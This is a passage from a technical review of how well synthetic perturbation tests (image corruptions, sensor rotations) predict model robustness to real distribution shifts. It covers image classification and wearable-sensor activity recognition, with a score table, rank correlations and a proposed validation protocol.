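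The type of change affected accuracy far more than the choice of method did. New people in UCI-HAR caused little trouble, but accuracy was below 50% with every method when the body position was new. The change of wearer in Maruyama's tests therefore appears to be among the easier real changes. None of the 16 methods builds in exact invariance to rotation, so HAROOD doesn't show whether CatEquiv's advantage would hold after a change of position.

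### Synthetic and natural shifts in images

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic and real changes in images on a much larger scale. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The synthetic conditions included adversarial attacks and the corruptions from ImageNet-C. The natural ones used unmodified pictures, such as new photographs of the same categories and neighbouring video frames.

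As with ImageNet-C's error score, a good result on shifted images may only reflect high accuracy on ordinary ones. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, using 78 models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

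If the curve predicts 70% accuracy on shifted data for models with 80% accuracy on ordinary data, a model that scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes often transferred little or not at all to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped, though it didn't always. Models trained to resist attacks were a partial exception. On one set of video frames, they beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points, but they were still 8.5 points less accurate than the same networks without such training.

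Later results for driving scenes are more favourable. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared each model's average score on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions with its average score on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. Across models, the correlation between the two averages was 0.76.

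Individual corruptions were much less consistent. The correlation was 0.87 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between changed brightness and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did (0.68). A synthetic corruption may therefore be a poor substitute for the real condition it is named after. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but they correlated raw scores. Better models tend to do better on everything, which could explain much of the 0.76 correlation. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Taori and colleagues, who removed this influence.

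### The nearest comparison for sensors

Baek and colleagues also evaluated their models on REALDISP, so the models' rankings under synthetic rotations and real displacements can be compared. They divided the data into five parts and tested on each in turn. Four parts contained ideal and self-placed recordings, and the fifth contained all the induced displacements. The synthetic test rotated each of the nine sensors separately, as on their other datasets. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. "Augmented" means trained on random rotations, which the invariant network didn't need.

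| Model | Original data | Synthetic rotations | Real displacements | Synthetic, augmented | Real, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant network | 91.9 | 91.9 | 85.3 | – | – |
| MLP-HAR | 88.5 | 39.7 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 74.7 |
| TinyHAR | 88.1 | 52.4 | 72.6 | 88.4 | 78.5 |
| MC-CNN | 87.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 87.2 | 74.8 |
| DeepConvLSTM | 87.0 | 53.4 | 67.7 | 87.7 | 72.9 |
| SA-HAR | 81.8 | 50.5 | 49.9 | 82.5 | 51.3 |

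The synthetic test picked the right winner but ranked the other models badly. MLP-HAR came last under synthetic rotations and second under real displacements. A rank correlation measures such agreement. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and there are $n$ models, it is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Without augmentation, it is 0.14 for all six models and −0.5 for the five ordinary ones.

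The mismatch is even larger for augmentation, which raised the five ordinary networks' synthetic scores by 32 to 49 points but changed their scores under real displacement by between −3 and +7 points. MLP-HAR had the largest synthetic gain and was the only one to get worse under real displacement. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the synthetic test was so severe. It rotated every sensor, often by a large angle, whereas in the real recordings two to five sensors stayed in place and the others were both moved and turned.

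The invariant network's lead in the synthetic test partly carried over to real displacement. Its lead over the best network without augmentation fell from 39 points to 8. Its lead over the best augmented network grew from 4 points to 7, so the synthetic test understated its advantage over augmentation. But the invariant network also did best on the original data, so some of its lead may come from strengths other than invariance.

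The original scores and the real ones rank the six models in the same order, partly because the original score is an average over five parts, one of which is the displaced recordings. Subtracting that part moves MLP-HAR from second to fifth and lowers the rank correlation to 0.6. The synthetic averages also include rotated copies of the displaced recordings, which can't be removed using the published figures. With only six models and three displaced volunteers, none of these correlations is precise. As Baek and colleagues note, the displaced recordings combine changes of position and orientation, so they don't test rotation by itself.

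### How to validate the synthetic tests

No published study appears to have ranked a set of models under synthetic time shifts, gains and rotations and then again on paired real recordings. One could go as follows:

1. Train about 30 different models. Include ordinary, augmented and exactly invariant ones, and average over several random seeds for each.
2. Recruit volunteers who aren't in the training data, and have each wear several synchronised phones at once. One is the reference phone. Each of the others differs from it in a single way: it is turned, it is another model of phone, or it sits further along the same body part or on a different one.
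3. Score every model on the reference phone's recordings, on synthetic versions of them with one perturbation at a time, and on the other phones' recordings.
4. For each real change, compute the rank correlation between the synthetic and real scores. Do the same with the clean scores in place of the synthetic ones.
5. Predict the real scores from the clean scores, as Taori and colleagues did, and check whether the synthetic scores explain the remaining differences between models.
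6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on resampled sets of volunteers to estimate the uncertainty.

Real time shifts require only the sliding windows described earlier, not a second phone. Step 5 is the most important because the synthetic test adds nothing to the choice of model if clean accuracy already predicts the real ranking equally well.

Two unrelated rankings are more likely to agree closely by chance when they cover few models. Their rank correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$ for $n$ models, which is 0.45 for six models and 0.19 for 30.

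Synchronised phones also make it possible to measure how much of a real change is a rotation. Let $x(t)$ be the reference phone's acceleration and $x'(t)$ the other phone's at the same moment. The evaluator finds the single rotation $R$ that minimises

$$\sum_t \|x'(t) - R\,x(t)\|^2,$$

and then scores each model on $x$, on $Rx$ and on $x'$. The change in score from $x$ to $Rx$ is the part that a rotation test can represent. The change from $Rx$ to $x'$ comes from everything else, such as a different position. For two phones strapped together the second part should be small, because points a centimetre apart on an arm turning at 4 radians per second differ by only 0.16 m/s². For phones on different body parts, it could be most of the change.

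An easier first step would be to use REALDISP, which is public and includes both accelerometer and gyroscope data. An evaluator could train Maruyama's networks on some volunteers' ideal recordings from one forearm sensor, then use the other volunteers to rank the networks twice, once on synthetic perturbations of their ideal recordings and once on their self-placed recordings. This would show whether CatEquiv keeps its lead when people put on the sensor themselves. It would not separate the effect of rotation from that of movement along the arm, because the ideal and self-placed sessions weren't simultaneous.
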